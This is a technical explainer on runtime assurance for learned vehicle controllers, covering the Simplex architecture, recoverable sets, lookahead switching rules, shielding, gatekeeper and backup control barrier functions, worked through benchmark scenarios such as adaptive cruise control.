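# Benchmark scenarios for runtime assurance of learned controllers: car following, platooning and collision avoidance

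## What runtime assurance is and what a test scenario contains

Runtime assurance is a method for keeping a machine, such as a car or an aircraft, safe while a controller that nobody has proved safe is driving it. A monitor tracks the machine as it runs and overrides that controller when safety requires it. The overridden controller is the untrusted controller (also called the advanced, nominal or primary controller), and it may be a trained neural network, a hand-written program or a person. The safety controller, or backup, takes over from it, and a switching rule chooses between the two at each step. Researchers test switching rules on a small set of simulated scenarios, in which a car follows another car, an aircraft follows a leader round a curve, or the members of a formation must avoid hitting buildings or one another.

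F-16 fighters have carried a runtime assurance system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, since 2014, with the pilot in the role of untrusted controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how it saved an aircraft over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It decided when to take over by checking whether the path of its own recovery manoeuvre was about to meet the terrain, and it used no model of the pilot.

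### Why learned controllers resist proof

A controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical score) can beat a hand-designed one in simulation, but showing that it is safe is much harder. Hobbs and colleagues cite the commercial aviation standard, which counts a failure as "extremely improbable" only if it occurs no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or some 114,000 years of continuous flight. No test programme can fly long enough to establish such a rate, and testing would have to restart every time the controller was retrained.

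An alternative to runtime assurance is to prove mathematically that a controller is safe. Researchers have done this for some neural controllers, but the networks' complexity and changing behaviour often make rigorous guarantees infeasible. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes three further practical problems. Inputs in the field drift from the training data, and an attacker can alter an image imperceptibly so that the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The hardware that speeds up neural networks also has widely varying delays, so even a correct command may arrive too late.

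A proof about the network alone would not cover the whole system. Information passes from sensors through perception and planning to physical action, and some of it may be lost at each boundary. For that reason, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a strong benchmark score for one model does not establish that the whole system stays within its limits.

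### Proving the fallback instead

With runtime assurance, engineers prove something simpler than the complex component itself. Sha explains the idea with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Engineers have a fast sorting program that they cannot verify and a slow one that they can. They let the fast program reorder the list, but not add, change or delete items, and then check in one quick pass whether the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

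Control is harder because often nobody can tell whether a single steering command is correct, but a monitor can check where the command leads. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car driving at a wall. With maximum deceleration *a* and remaining distance *D*, the car can stop in time only if its speed is at most √(2*aD*). If the wall is 10 m away and the maximum deceleration is 5 m/s², the limit is 10 m/s. At 12 m/s, the car will hit the wall even if it immediately brakes as hard as it can.

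Two sets of states therefore matter. The unsafe set contains the states the machine must never enter, such as contact with the wall. The recoverable set contains only safe states, and the safety controller, once in charge, keeps the machine within it. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a set *R* as recoverable if it contains no unsafe state and one step under the safety controller from any state in *R* leads to a state in *R*.

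The guarantee follows by induction. The machine starts in *R*. At each step, the untrusted controller acts only if its command leads to another state in *R*; otherwise the safety controller acts, which keeps the machine in *R* by definition. The machine therefore never leaves *R*, so it never becomes unsafe. The proof doesn't depend on any property of the untrusted controller, so it gets no harder when that controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it after an update.

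Safety now depends on other conditions. Sha requires that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, that the simple one runs on time, and that it works. The prediction of the next state must also be right, and a guarantee derived from a model no longer holds when the real machine departs far from that model. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance does not replace having some confidence in the primary controller. Engineers often cannot compute the recoverable set, so many practical rules use lookahead, which predicts the motion for a fixed time and tests whether it stays in a more convenient set.

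### From factory upgrades to neural networks

The idea grew out of industrial software. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a line manager who refused to install a research department's improvement to a production process because the last change to the control code had stopped the plant. The usual protection, running copies of a program on several computers and taking a majority vote, did not help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the ones running the old code outvote them. If engineers upgrade a majority and the new code has a bug, the system fails.

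The Simplex architecture lets different programs run side by side and allows a trusted safety unit to lock out a faulty new one. In one demonstration, it controlled an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller keeps moving its base, and the audience was invited to insert bugs into the control software while it ran. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the design to a vapour deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing. Sha finds the same principle in the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated new flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the new controller, the aircraft should stay within the envelope that the secondary controller can stabilise.

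Over time, the risky new controller in this pairing came to be a learned one. The standards body ASTM has published a standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft, and Miller and colleagues counted more than 200 papers on the subject between 2020 and late 2023. Nesti and colleagues ran a neural controller and its fallback in two isolated virtual machines on one chip, and tested this setup on a real pendulum and a small rover. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the pairing from control to perception, and Zheng and colleagues propose it for machines that incorporate large foundation models. They describe the design as separating "capability" from "authority", meaning that the learned part proposes commands and the monitor decides whether they reach the motors.

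### Switching and filtering

A switching rule passes on either the untrusted controller's command or the safety controller's command, unchanged. A safety filter may also alter the command. Suppose the untrusted controller of a following car commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², the highest safe acceleration is 0.5 m/s², and the safety controller would brake at 3 m/s². A switching rule applies the brakes, while a filter can reduce the acceleration to 0.5 m/s².

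*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three runtime assurance methods. Two of them, Model Predictive Shielding and gatekeeper, use either the nominal or the backup controller. The third, Backup CBF, solves a small optimisation problem at each step and outputs the admissible command nearest to the one requested. CBF stands for control barrier function, a formula that limits how quickly the system may approach unsafe states.

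The sources disagree about whether switching or filtering causes chatter, meaning abrupt jumps in the command. Hobbs and colleagues associate it with switching. They say it wears out actuators and jolts passengers, and that a filter removes it but needs more computation. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, attribute chatter to filters. They criticize Simplex because it confines the untrusted controller to the certified region of the safety controller. Whether chatter occurs probably depends largely on the implementation. A switch can reduce its own chatter by keeping the safety controller active until a separate release condition holds, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists rules for handing control back among the requirements for safe switching.

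The terminology is also unsettled. Both Hobbs and colleagues and Kim and colleagues call all of these methods filters, including switches. *RTAEval* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes switches from filters. This matters for the benchmark scenarios because RTAEval's published examples test only switches, though the paper mentions filtering as a possible extension.

### The parts of a scenario

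RTAEval is a Python framework for running different switching rules on the same task and measuring the outcomes. Each task, called a scenario, consists of the vehicle's dynamics, an untrusted controller, a safety controller, one or more unsafe sets, the starting states and a duration.

The dynamics are a function that takes the present state and a command and returns the state one time step later. For car following, the function is a double integrator, in which the commanded acceleration changes speed and speed changes position. For motion in the plane, it describes a Dubins vehicle, which moves only in the direction it faces. An unsafe set can be a point, a ball, a box or a flat-sided solid, and it can move. Every scenario includes an unsafe ball centred on the leader that moves with it. The three example scenarios from Miller and colleagues last 10, 20 and 40 simulated seconds. With a time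 step of 0.05 seconds, these durations correspond to 200, 400 and 800 decisions for each vehicle.

Changing any of these parts, even the safety controller, produces a different test. The recoverable set depends on the safety controller, so a stronger one can give the untrusted controller more freedom to act with the same vehicle and obstacles.

The untrusted controllers in these scenarios are hand-written. The one for car following always applies either full acceleration or full braking. Because the safety argument assumes nothing about the untrusted controller, even one this crude is a fair test of whether a switching rule fails, at least in the states the controller visits. The test doesn't show how much of a trained controller's performance would remain when the switching rule interrupts it. Jäger and colleagues do shield a trained controller, which learned by behavioural cloning (imitating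 recorded demonstrations).

### One pass through the loop

RTAEval executes a scenario as a loop. The paper's sample code sets up a car-following run with 0.1-second steps.

1. Observe. The follower is at position 0 and the leader at position 5, both moving at speed 1. The follower is supposed to stay 10 behind the leader, at −5, so it is 5 too far forward. The framework also places the unsafe set around the leader.
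2. Compute both commands. The untrusted controller calls for full braking. The safety controller calls for braking in proportion to the error of 5; the speeds already match, so they contribute nothing.
3. Decide. The switching rule receives the observed state and picks the command that the vehicle will use.
4. Move. The follower advances by its old speed times the step, to 0.1, and its speed drops by a tenth of the chosen deceleration.
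5. Record. The framework stores the states of the vehicles and the unsafe set, the controller in charge and the time that the decision took.

The code simplifies the second step. The switching rule returns only a label, "safety" or "untrusted", and the vehicle's own function then runs the controller with that label. The result is the same for a switch, but a filter that blends two commands would need both commands first.

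At the end of a run, the framework reports computation times, distances to the unsafe sets and to other vehicles, and the number of switches. It also reports the usage share, which is the percentage of time steps in which the untrusted controller is active, and the minimum time to collision, which is the time until impact if all vehicles continue their current motion. The bookkeeping during a run takes little computing time, and in the published runs the switching logic took 77 to 99 percent of the execution time.

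### Five scenarios of growing size

In their October 2023 study of learned switching rules, Miller and colleagues arranged five scenarios by complexity. In each, one or more followers try to hold a position relative to a leader without entering a ball around the leader.

| Scenario | Degrees of freedom | Control dimension | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 4 | 1 | The base case: motion along a line, with acceleration as the only command |
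| Dubins | 12 | 2 | Steering, behind a leader that moves in circles |
| Dubins with obstacles | 15 | 2 | A rectangular obstacle in the follower's path, which the safety controller must also avoid |
| Aircraft | 21 | 3 | Altitude and pitch, with the ground and buildings to avoid |
| Fleet | 30 | 8 | Four followers that must also avoid one another |

The control dimension is the number of separate inputs the controllers produce. It is eight in the fleet because each of the four followers has a turning rate and an acceleration. A central switching rule decides for all four followers at once, so it chooses among sixteen combinations at every step.

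The degrees of freedom are the numbers needed to describe the scenario, and they cover more than the vehicles. Two Dubins vehicles have four state variables each (two coordinates, a heading and a speed), or eight in total. The paper elsewhere calls this model 8-dimensional and the aircraft model 12-dimensional, but the table lists 12 and 21 degrees of freedom for them. The column is best read as a rough measure of a scenario's size.

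Scenarios with similar names can also differ. The "Dubins" scenario in RTAEval contains a building, so its nearest counterpart in the later series is the third scenario, not the second. A larger scenario is also not necessarily harder. When Miller and colleagues trained neural networks to act as switching rules, they needed layers of 1,024 units to get a safe rule for the plain Dubins scenario, but only 512 for the fleet.

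## How the competing switching rules decide

At every step, a switching rule decides whether the untrusted controller may act. Most rules do this by lookahead, and Miller and colleagues give the simplest version a general form that varies only in the choice of a set of states *P*. The *P*-lookahead rule lets the untrusted controller act if its next step would end in *P*, and otherwise the safety controller acts.

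### Looking ahead for unsafe states

Safe-set lookahead is the obvious switching rule and a popular one, but it is unsafe. It lets *P* contain every state outside the unsafe set, so the untrusted controller stays in charge until its next step would break the safety requirement. Miller and colleagues mention an air collision avoidance system for fighter aircraft that uses a version of this rule. They show that the rule is unsafe through an example machine with three states. The table lists where each controller takes this machine and a second one that exposes a different weakness. The only unsafe state is *crash*, and no controller can leave it.

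| Present state | Controller in charge | First machine goes to | Second machine goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | safety | start | start |
| start | untrusted | edge | edge |
| edge | safety | crash | crash |
| edge | untrusted | crash | start |

When the first machine is in *start*, the untrusted controller's next step leads to *edge*. The rule lets it act because *edge* is not unsafe, but from there both controllers lead to *crash*. The safety controller could have kept the machine in *start* forever, but it gets control one step too late.

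A rule that simulates the untrusted controller for *T* steps and switches if it finds a violation can fail in the same way, however large *T* is. Suppose a chain of *T* states replaces *edge*, with each state leading to the next whichever controller acts, and the last leading to *crash*. The prediction from *start* ends just before the crash, so the rule again lets the untrusted controller act, after which neither controller can prevent the crash.

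For any one finite-state machine, a long enough lookahead would work. If a deterministic run avoids the unsafe set for as many steps as the machine has states, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat the same safe states from then on. But a vehicle model has an enormous number of states, so this lookahead would be very long. The rule would also admit the untrusted controller only where it would stay safe forever on its own, which nobody can count on.

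Because vehicles have inertia, a fixed lookahead can be too short in one state and far too cautious in another. The car driving at a wall, with a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s², needs 12²/(2 × 5) = 14.4 m to stop from 12 m/s. If the untrusted controller holds that speed, a one-second lookahead predicts contact only once the wall is within 12 m, when braking can no longer prevent it. A lookahead of 1.2 seconds would be just enough. At 24 m/s the car needs 57.6 m to stop, so the lookahead must be 2.4 seconds. At 5 m/s, that same 2.4-second lookahead takes control away from the untrusted controller 12 m from the wall, although the car could stop in 2.5 m.

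### Looking ahead into a recoverable set

The remedy is to use a recoverable set *R* as *P*. The *R*-lookahead rule is then safe if the starting state lies in *R*. Miller and colleagues prove this by the induction given earlier, since the next state is again in *R* whichever controller acts.

In the first machine, the only non-empty recoverable set is {*start*}. The rule blocks the step to *edge*, so the machine stays safe. The condition on the starting state is needed because no rule can protect a machine that begins in *edge*. Engineers have some choice of *R*. Any union of recoverable sets is also recoverable, so there is a single largest one. A smaller set gives the same guarantee but blocks more commands.

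Even with the largest recoverable set, the *R*-lookahead rule can block the untrusted controller unnecessarily. In the second machine, the untrusted controller leads from *edge* back to *start*, so it could act at every step without crashing. But the safety controller crashes from *edge*, so {*start*} is still the only non-empty recoverable set. The rule therefore blocks the untrusted controller at every step, giving it a usage share of 0 percent when 100 percent would have been safe.

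This happens because the definition refers only to the safety controller. Similarly, a car on a level crossing can safely drive on, but a safety controller that simply brakes would leave it on the rails. A rule that requires the car to be able to brake safely after the next step will never let it cross.

### SimRTA, ReachRTA and RLRTA

Miller and colleagues tested three rules on their five scenarios. SimRTA and ReachRTA are lookahead rules, and RLRTA is a trained neural network.

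A vehicle's exact state is rarely known, so both lookahead rules start from a set of possible states, which a state estimator computes from sensor readings. They then predict where the untrusted controller could take the vehicle from that set within a time *T*. SimRTA runs simulations from the set, which takes little computation, but a finite number of simulations can miss a dangerous case. ReachRTA uses Verse, a Python library for analysing scenarios with several agents, to compute an over-approximation of the reachable set. This contains every state that the vehicle could reach according to the model, and usually some that it could not. ReachRTA therefore misses no violation that the model permits within *T*, but it may switch because of a state that the vehicle would never enter.

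ReachRTA is rigorous in its prediction but not in its choice of *P*. The recoverable set was too hard to compute in four of the five scenarios, so both rules test against the safe set there and are open to the trap in the first machine. Miller and colleagues derived a recoverable set by formula only for car following, and both rules still had violations in some of those runs.

RLRTA's network receives an observation of the vehicles and outputs the controller to use, without making any prediction at run time. Miller and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 20 rounds of 200,000 simulated steps each. Episodes lasted 150 steps in car following and 400 in the other scenarios, but ended early if there was a safety violation. In the main version, the network earned a reward of 1 for every step in which the untrusted controller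 was in charge. In another, it earned 1 for every step that the follower spent in a target region near the leader. They tested the network after each round and kept the highest-scoring one among those that proved safe.

### Making collisions too expensive

A network rewarded for using the untrusted controller has no incentive to avoid collisions unless it is also penalized for them. Engineers usually set this penalty by trial and error. Miller and colleagues derive a penalty that is provably large enough.

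Their theorem concerns a machine with *n* states and deterministic transitions. Rewards are never negative, and the largest reward for one step is *r*_max. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the value of later rewards, so that a reward at step *i* counts γ^*i* times its face value. Now leave the reward unchanged in all safe states, and replace it in every unsafe state with a penalty of

*r*_max / (γ^*n* (1 − γ)).

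Three things follow:

- Some stationary policy, meaning one whose choice depends only on the present state, achieves the highest possible total under the changed rewards.
- A safe policy exists if and only if that highest total is at least zero.
- If it is, every optimal stationary policy for the changed rewards is safe, and no safe policy earns more of the original reward.

The penalty is set large enough to outweigh everything the machine could ever earn. Collecting *r*_max at every step forever would give the largest possible discounted total, *r*_max/(1 − γ). Discounting also shrinks the penalty, by a factor γ^*k* if the violation happens at step *k*. But a stationary policy that has not reached an unsafe state before step *n* never will, because by then it is repeating itself. So *k* is less than *n*, and even after discounting the penalty exceeds *r*_max/(1 − γ). An unsafe stationary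 policy therefore always has a negative total, while a safe one has a total of zero or more.

This argument does not require the policy to be optimal. Any stationary policy whose total is at least zero is safe, so imperfect training can reduce the usage share without making the policy unsafe. Engineers can rely on this only if they know the total exactly and use the full penalty, and practice differs from the theorem on these points.

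With *r*_max = 1 and the discount factor of 0.995 that Miller and colleagues used, a run's total discounted reward is at most 200. The penalty grows rapidly with the number of states, *n*. Car following takes four numbers to describe, so a coarse grid with 100 values for each has 100 million states, and the penalty would have more than 217,000 digits. At only about 140,000 states, the penalty already exceeds the largest number that double-precision arithmetic can store.

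Miller and colleagues therefore replace *n* with the maximum number of steps in an episode. The penalty becomes about 424 for car following (150 steps) and about 1,485 for the other scenarios (400 steps). *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by largely the same group, uses the same substitution.

Within an episode, the argument still works. In car following, the discounted penalty for a collision at the last step is 424 × 0.995^149, or about 201, which is more than the total reward the run could have collected. But the substitution ignores what happens after the episode. Suppose the follower enters a state at step 395 from which a collision at step 405 is unavoidable. In a 400-step episode, it receives no penalty for that collision. This is the same trap as in the first machine, but at the end of the episode. A policy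 that doesn't take time into account is partly protected, because it would make the same choice in the same state earlier on, where the penalty would apply. That doesn't help with states that first arise near the end. With the substitution, a non-negative total also no longer shows that a policy exists that is safe forever.

The required penalty is larger when transitions are random. A rare collision may then hardly affect the average reward, so Miller and colleagues divide the penalty by the probability of the least likely path of *n* steps. If the rarest outcome of a single step has a probability of 0.1, that path could have a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁵⁰ over 150 steps, and the penalty of 424 would grow to about 4 × 10¹⁵², which is useless for training.

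Training can also miss the best policy. In the scenarios with obstacles and with a fleet, ReachRTA avoided violations while keeping the untrusted controller in charge for longer than RLRTA did, and Miller and colleagues conclude that the trained policy was safe but not optimal. Zeitler and colleagues measured the shortfall on a task with a known optimum, in which a satellite moves to a new orbit using as little energy as possible. Their best policy used 57 percent more energy than the optimum, but only 37 percent more when they put another satellite in the way. The policy came closer to the optimum on the harder task, which suggests that chance in training had a large effect on the result.

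The theorem is also specific to safety, and Zeitler and colleagues show that it does not extend to requirements such as "reach this region eventually". In their example, the machine can earn rewards by going back and forth before it enters the goal, but earns nothing once inside. Another round trip always adds reward, so for every policy that reaches the goal there is a better one that reaches it later, and no best policy exists.

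### Black-Box Simplex: keeping a checked plan

All the guarantees so far concern a fixed safety controller, and the recoverable set requires someone to show in advance where that controller works. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, machines that software controls.) The safety controller may be an unverified neural network. Instead, the monitor does more checking while the machine runs and always keeps a plan that has already passed its checks.

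The plan is a finite list of commands. The machine executes them in order and then repeats the last one forever. Mehmood and colleagues call a list permanently safe if the machine stays within its limits at every future step when it follows the list, whatever disturbances occur. Each step then proceeds as follows:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The safety controller builds a list that begins with this command and continues with its own attempt to reach safety.
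3. The monitor checks whether the new list is permanently safe. If so, the new list replaces the stored one. If not, or if the check takes too long, the stored list remains.
4. The machine executes the first command of the stored list, and the monitor removes that command.

Consider a car that moves at 10 m/s towards a wall 25 m away, can brake at 5 m/s², and receives one command per second. The untrusted controller proposes coasting, and the safety controller extends this to the list "coast, brake, brake, hold". The car would coast to 15 m from the wall and then stop within 10 m, leaving a gap of 5 m, so the monitor accepts the list. The car coasts, and "brake, brake, hold" remains stored. A second later, the untrusted controller proposes coasting again. The car would then be only 5 m from the wall when it began to brake, and would hit it. The monitor rejects the new list, and the car follows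 the stored one and stops 5 m from the wall.

The safety theorem requires a permanently safe command list at the start and a monitor that accepts only permanently safe lists. Executing and then removing the first command of such a list leaves a list that is permanently safe from the next state. Replacing the list also preserves the property, because the monitor must accept the new one. The stored list is therefore permanently safe at every step, regardless of what either controller outputs.

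A monitor that rejects everything would satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues add a second theorem on transparency. It gives three conditions under which the untrusted controller's command reaches the machine at every step. First, each of the untrusted controller's commands must lead to a state from which some permanently safe list exists. Second, the safety controller must find a permanently safe list beginning with the proposed command whenever one exists. Third, the monitor must accept every permanently safe list. These conditions are far more demanding than those for safety. A planner based on numerical optimisation can fail to find a safe list that exists, and a monitor that over-approximates the effect of disturbances will reject some safe ones.

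The design can solve the second machine. If the table's two controller columns stand for two available commands, the list "untrusted, untrusted, safety" moves the machine from *start* to *edge* and back to *start*, where it stays. This list is permanently safe and begins with the untrusted command, so a safety controller that is free to propose it will keep the untrusted controller in charge at every step.

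Miller and colleagues classify Black-Box Simplex as safe only under the added condition that all safe states form a recoverable set for the safety controller. The theorem does not include this condition, and its proof does not use it. The main difficulty is showing that a list of stored commands is safe forever. This is easy if the machine can stop or land and stay there. For a machine that must keep moving, it requires a geometric argument or a region in which a known controller is stable. Stored commands also cannot react to events. If there are disturbances, the set of states the vehicle might be in grows with every step of the list, and the monitor has to confirm that the whole set is safe.

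### Model predictive shielding: simulating the fallback

Model predictive shielding tests recoverability by simulation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani (2019) assumes that the dynamics are known and deterministic, and that there is a small invariant set of states from which the safety controller is certain to keep the system safe. For a walking robot, these could be states in which it stands still and upright.

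At each step, the rule simulates one step of the untrusted controller, followed by up to *N* steps of the safety controller. If the simulated machine reaches the invariant set within these steps without first leaving the safe states, the untrusted controller may act. Otherwise, the safety controller acts. The amount of computation grows in proportion to *N*. If a check takes too long, the rule can count it as failed, which reduces use of the untrusted controller but does not reduce safety.

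SimRTA also simulates, but it runs the untrusted controller for the whole simulation and checks whether it becomes unsafe, whereas shielding runs that controller for one step and then checks whether the system can still be kept safe. For the car approaching the wall, shielding adapts to the speed automatically, because the simulated braking takes longer when the car is faster. Neither baseline in the experiments by Miller and colleagues works like shielding, so their results do not show whether a trained switching rule would outperform it.

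The proof is the same as for recoverable sets. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that every recoverable state is safe and that the safety controller never leaves the recoverable states. For example, if the controller can reach the invariant set in ten steps from the current state, it can reach it in nine from the next. Shielding is therefore *R*-lookahead without computing *R* in advance, since the monitor only has to decide whether one particular state belongs to *R*.

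The safety controller in Bastani's design has one part that tries to bring the machine to rest and another that holds it there. Without the first part, only the resting states would be recoverable, and the machine would never move. Any controller can serve as the first part, including a trained network. If it performs badly, more checks fail and the untrusted controller acts less often, but the safety guarantee still holds. Full braking may be enough for a car. A balanced pole is harder because the slightest push topples it, so Bastani uses a standard linear controller and computes a region around the upright position where that controller provably works.

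Because real dynamics are rarely known exactly, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) applies the same check to a model learned from data. A Gaussian process predicts the next state and the uncertainty of that prediction, so the simulation produces a widening range of possible states instead of a single path. The check therefore guarantees safety with high probability rather than with certainty.

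### gatekeeper: searching for a later switch

Shielding is a form of *R*-lookahead, so it fails on the second machine in the same way. The check simulates one step to *edge* and then a handover to the safety controller. This simulation ends in a crash, so the untrusted controller never acts.

The gatekeeper method also requires a safe fallback, but the fallback need not begin after one step. In *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) describe a candidate trajectory that follows the untrusted controller's plan until some switching time and then follows a backup manoeuvre, which must reach a backup set within a fixed time. Like Bastani's invariant set, the backup set contains only safe states, and the safety controller keeps the system inside it. A candidate is valid if it stays safe from now until the end of the backup manoeuvre.

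This finite check is enough for safety at all later times. It establishes safety until the end of the manoeuvre, when the vehicle is in the backup set, and the safety controller then keeps it there. The monitor commits to a valid candidate, and the vehicle follows it. At the next update the monitor searches again, and if it finds no valid candidate, it keeps the earlier commitment. As in Black-Box Simplex, the vehicle always has a complete safe plan, provided that it had one at the start.

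On the second machine, a switch after one step is invalid, but a switch after two steps is valid because the machine is back in *start*, where the safety controller can hold it. The monitor commits to those two steps and can do so again each time the machine returns to *start*, so the untrusted controller acts throughout. On the first machine, no switching time after *start* is valid, so the monitor correctly blocks the untrusted controller. The car may now go over the level crossing if the search extends far enough to include a switch on the other side.

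Agrawal and Panagou also bound how much worse the result can be when the monitor chooses only a switching time instead of optimising the whole trajectory. The vehicle follows the untrusted controller's plan exactly until the switch, so deviation can build up only between the switch and the end of the planning horizon. Suppose deviation is measured as the time the vehicle spends off the plan. If the horizon is 10 seconds and the monitor finds a valid switch at 7 seconds, then no safe trajectory that ends in the backup set can reduce that time by more than 3 seconds. The monitor can compute this bound as it runs, and it searches only over the switching time.

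### Comparing rules by the states they leave alone

Kim and colleagues compare shielding, gatekeeper and backup control barrier functions by the set of states in which each method passes on the untrusted controller's command unchanged, which they call the filter-inactive set. This lets them compare switches with a filter that alters commands.

Shielding accepts a state if a switch after exactly one update interval is valid, whereas gatekeeper accepts it if a switch is valid at some positive time up to the search horizon. As long as the horizon is at least one update interval, gatekeeper therefore accepts every state that shielding accepts, and shielding is the special case in which the search checks only one switch time. The second machine is an example where gatekeeper also accepts states that shielding rejects.

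This result holds for one state at a time, at moments when both methods perform a new check. Over a whole run, the two methods steer the vehicle through different states, so the theorem alone does not prove that gatekeeper will have the higher usage share. Gatekeeper also behaves much like shielding if its search horizon is too short to reach the far side of the level crossing, or if its grid of switching times skips the valid ones. A longer horizon and a finer grid take more computation.

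*Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) keeps the vehicle in states from which the safety controller could take over immediately, keep it safe and bring it to a known invariant set in a fixed time. At every step, the method simulates this takeover, normally without carrying it out, and uses the predicted path to limit the present command. Each point on that path has a safety margin, such as the distance to a wall, and the command may not reduce any margin faster than a rate that depends on that margin's current size. Of the commands that meet these limits, the method picks the one nearest to the request.

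In the wall example, the car moves at 10 m/s and needs 10 m to stop. Suppose that each margin may shrink, per second, by at most twice its present size. If the wall is 15 m away or more, coasting satisfies every limit, so the filter does not change a coasting command. At 12 m, full braking would stop the car 2 m short of the wall, and the limits require it to brake at about 3.3 m/s². The filter brakes at that rate, whereas a switching rule would brake at the full 5 m/s².

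Predicting the braking path also allows the safety limit to restrict the acceleration command directly. A limit on how fast the present distance to the wall may shrink would not do this, because that rate depends on speed, which acceleration changes only over time. The distance that would remain after braking responds to acceleration immediately. Chen and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the command always affects the barrier directly. They also compared the resulting safe sets with those from slower methods that compute nearly the largest possible set, and found that the two were close in many practical problems when the safety controller was good.

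Backup control barrier functions are inactive in states where the requested command already satisfies all the limits. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts every state in the interior of this inactive set. From an interior state, the filter would leave the untrusted controller alone for at least a short time, and the safety controller could still recover the vehicle throughout that time. Switching at the end of it is therefore valid. On the boundary there may be no such interval, so the result does not cover boundary states.

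The theorem assumes that gatekeeper can switch after any length of time, however short. At 17 m from the wall, the barrier function permits coasting. A switch after half a second is valid, since the car would then be 12 m away and could stop in 10 m. But if shielding and gatekeeper can switch only at whole seconds, neither permits coasting, because after a full second the car would be 7 m away. With updates every tenth of a second, both would permit coasting down to 11 m, well after the barrier function had begun to slow the car. The order in which the methods intervene in a test can thus depend on the update interval and the permitted rate of shrinkage, both of which the engineer chooses.

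Kim and colleagues attribute much of the remaining caution in these methods to what they call "safety evaluation on backup". The monitor assesses the untrusted controller by whether the backup manoeuvre would work, even when the untrusted controller would have stayed safe by itself. Searching over switching times reduces this problem but does not remove it, and a weak safety controller or an inaccurate model makes all three methods more restrictive.

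Using several fallbacks also reduces the dependence on one manoeuvre. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) simulates a library of fallbacks in parallel, keeps those whose predicted paths are safe and leave some command available, and chooses the one that permits the widest range of commands. The paper distinguishes a backup policy, which provably reaches a set where it can stay safe forever, from a fallback policy, which is a manoeuvre worth trying but has no such guarantee. A safe prediction for a fallback policy therefore does not rule out a collision just beyond the prediction horizon.

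## Car following in one dimension: the adaptive cruise control scenario

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance behind the car in front. It is the smallest of the five scenarios for testing runtime assurance. The follower cannot steer around the leader and can only change its speed, which takes time. The scenario therefore isolates the effect of inertia on how late the system can switch to the safety controller.

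### Two cars on a line

Miller and colleagues describe each car by its position and speed. Write *x* and *v* for the follower and *x*_L and *v*_L for the leader. Both cars are double integrators:

- Leader: d*x*_L/d*t* = *v*_L, with *v*_L constant.
- Follower: d*x*/d*t* = *v* and d*v*/d*t* = *u*, where the command *u* lies between −*a* and *a*.

Both controllers steer towards the point a distance *d* behind the leader. The untrusted controller, of a kind called "bang-bang", sets *u* = *a* if the follower is at or behind the target point and *u* = −*a* if it is ahead of it. The safety controller reacts in proportion to the errors in position and speed:

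*u* = *k*₁((*x*_L − *d*) − *x*) + *k*₂(*v*_L − *v*).

The gains *k*₁ and *k*₂ are positive constants. The unsafe set is a ball of radius *c* around the leader, with *c* smaller than *d*, so the follower violates safety when it comes within *c* of the leader.

Because the leader's speed is constant, only the gap *g* = *x*_L − *x* and the closing speed *w* = *v* − *v*_L matter. The gap shrinks at the rate *w*, and *w* changes at the rate *u*. These equations don't depend on the leader's speed, so following a car on a motorway is the same problem as driving up to a parked one.

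The bang-bang controller does not use the closing speed. The follower accelerates all the way to the target point, arrives there at its highest closing speed, and only then brakes. While this controller is in control, |*g* − *d*| + *w*²/(2*a*) stays constant, so the follower swings back and forth without damping and overshoots the target by as much as it started behind it. Without intervention, it enters the unsafe ball if this constant is at least *d* − *c*. With *d* = 10 m, the following distance in RTAEval's sample code, and *c* = 5 m, a follower that starts at the leader's speed with a gap of 14 m gets no closer than 6 m. With a starting gap of 16 m, it comes within 4 m.

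### How late the switch can be

Suppose first that the safety controller brakes as hard as the car can. Removing a closing speed *w* then uses up *w*²/(2*a*) of the gap, so the follower needs a gap of at least

*c* + *w*²/(2*a*).

With *c* = 5 m, a closing speed of 6 m/s and maximum braking of 3 m/s², the minimum safe gap is 5 + 6²/(2 × 3) = 11 m. At any smaller gap, no command can stop the follower from coming within 5 m of the lead car.

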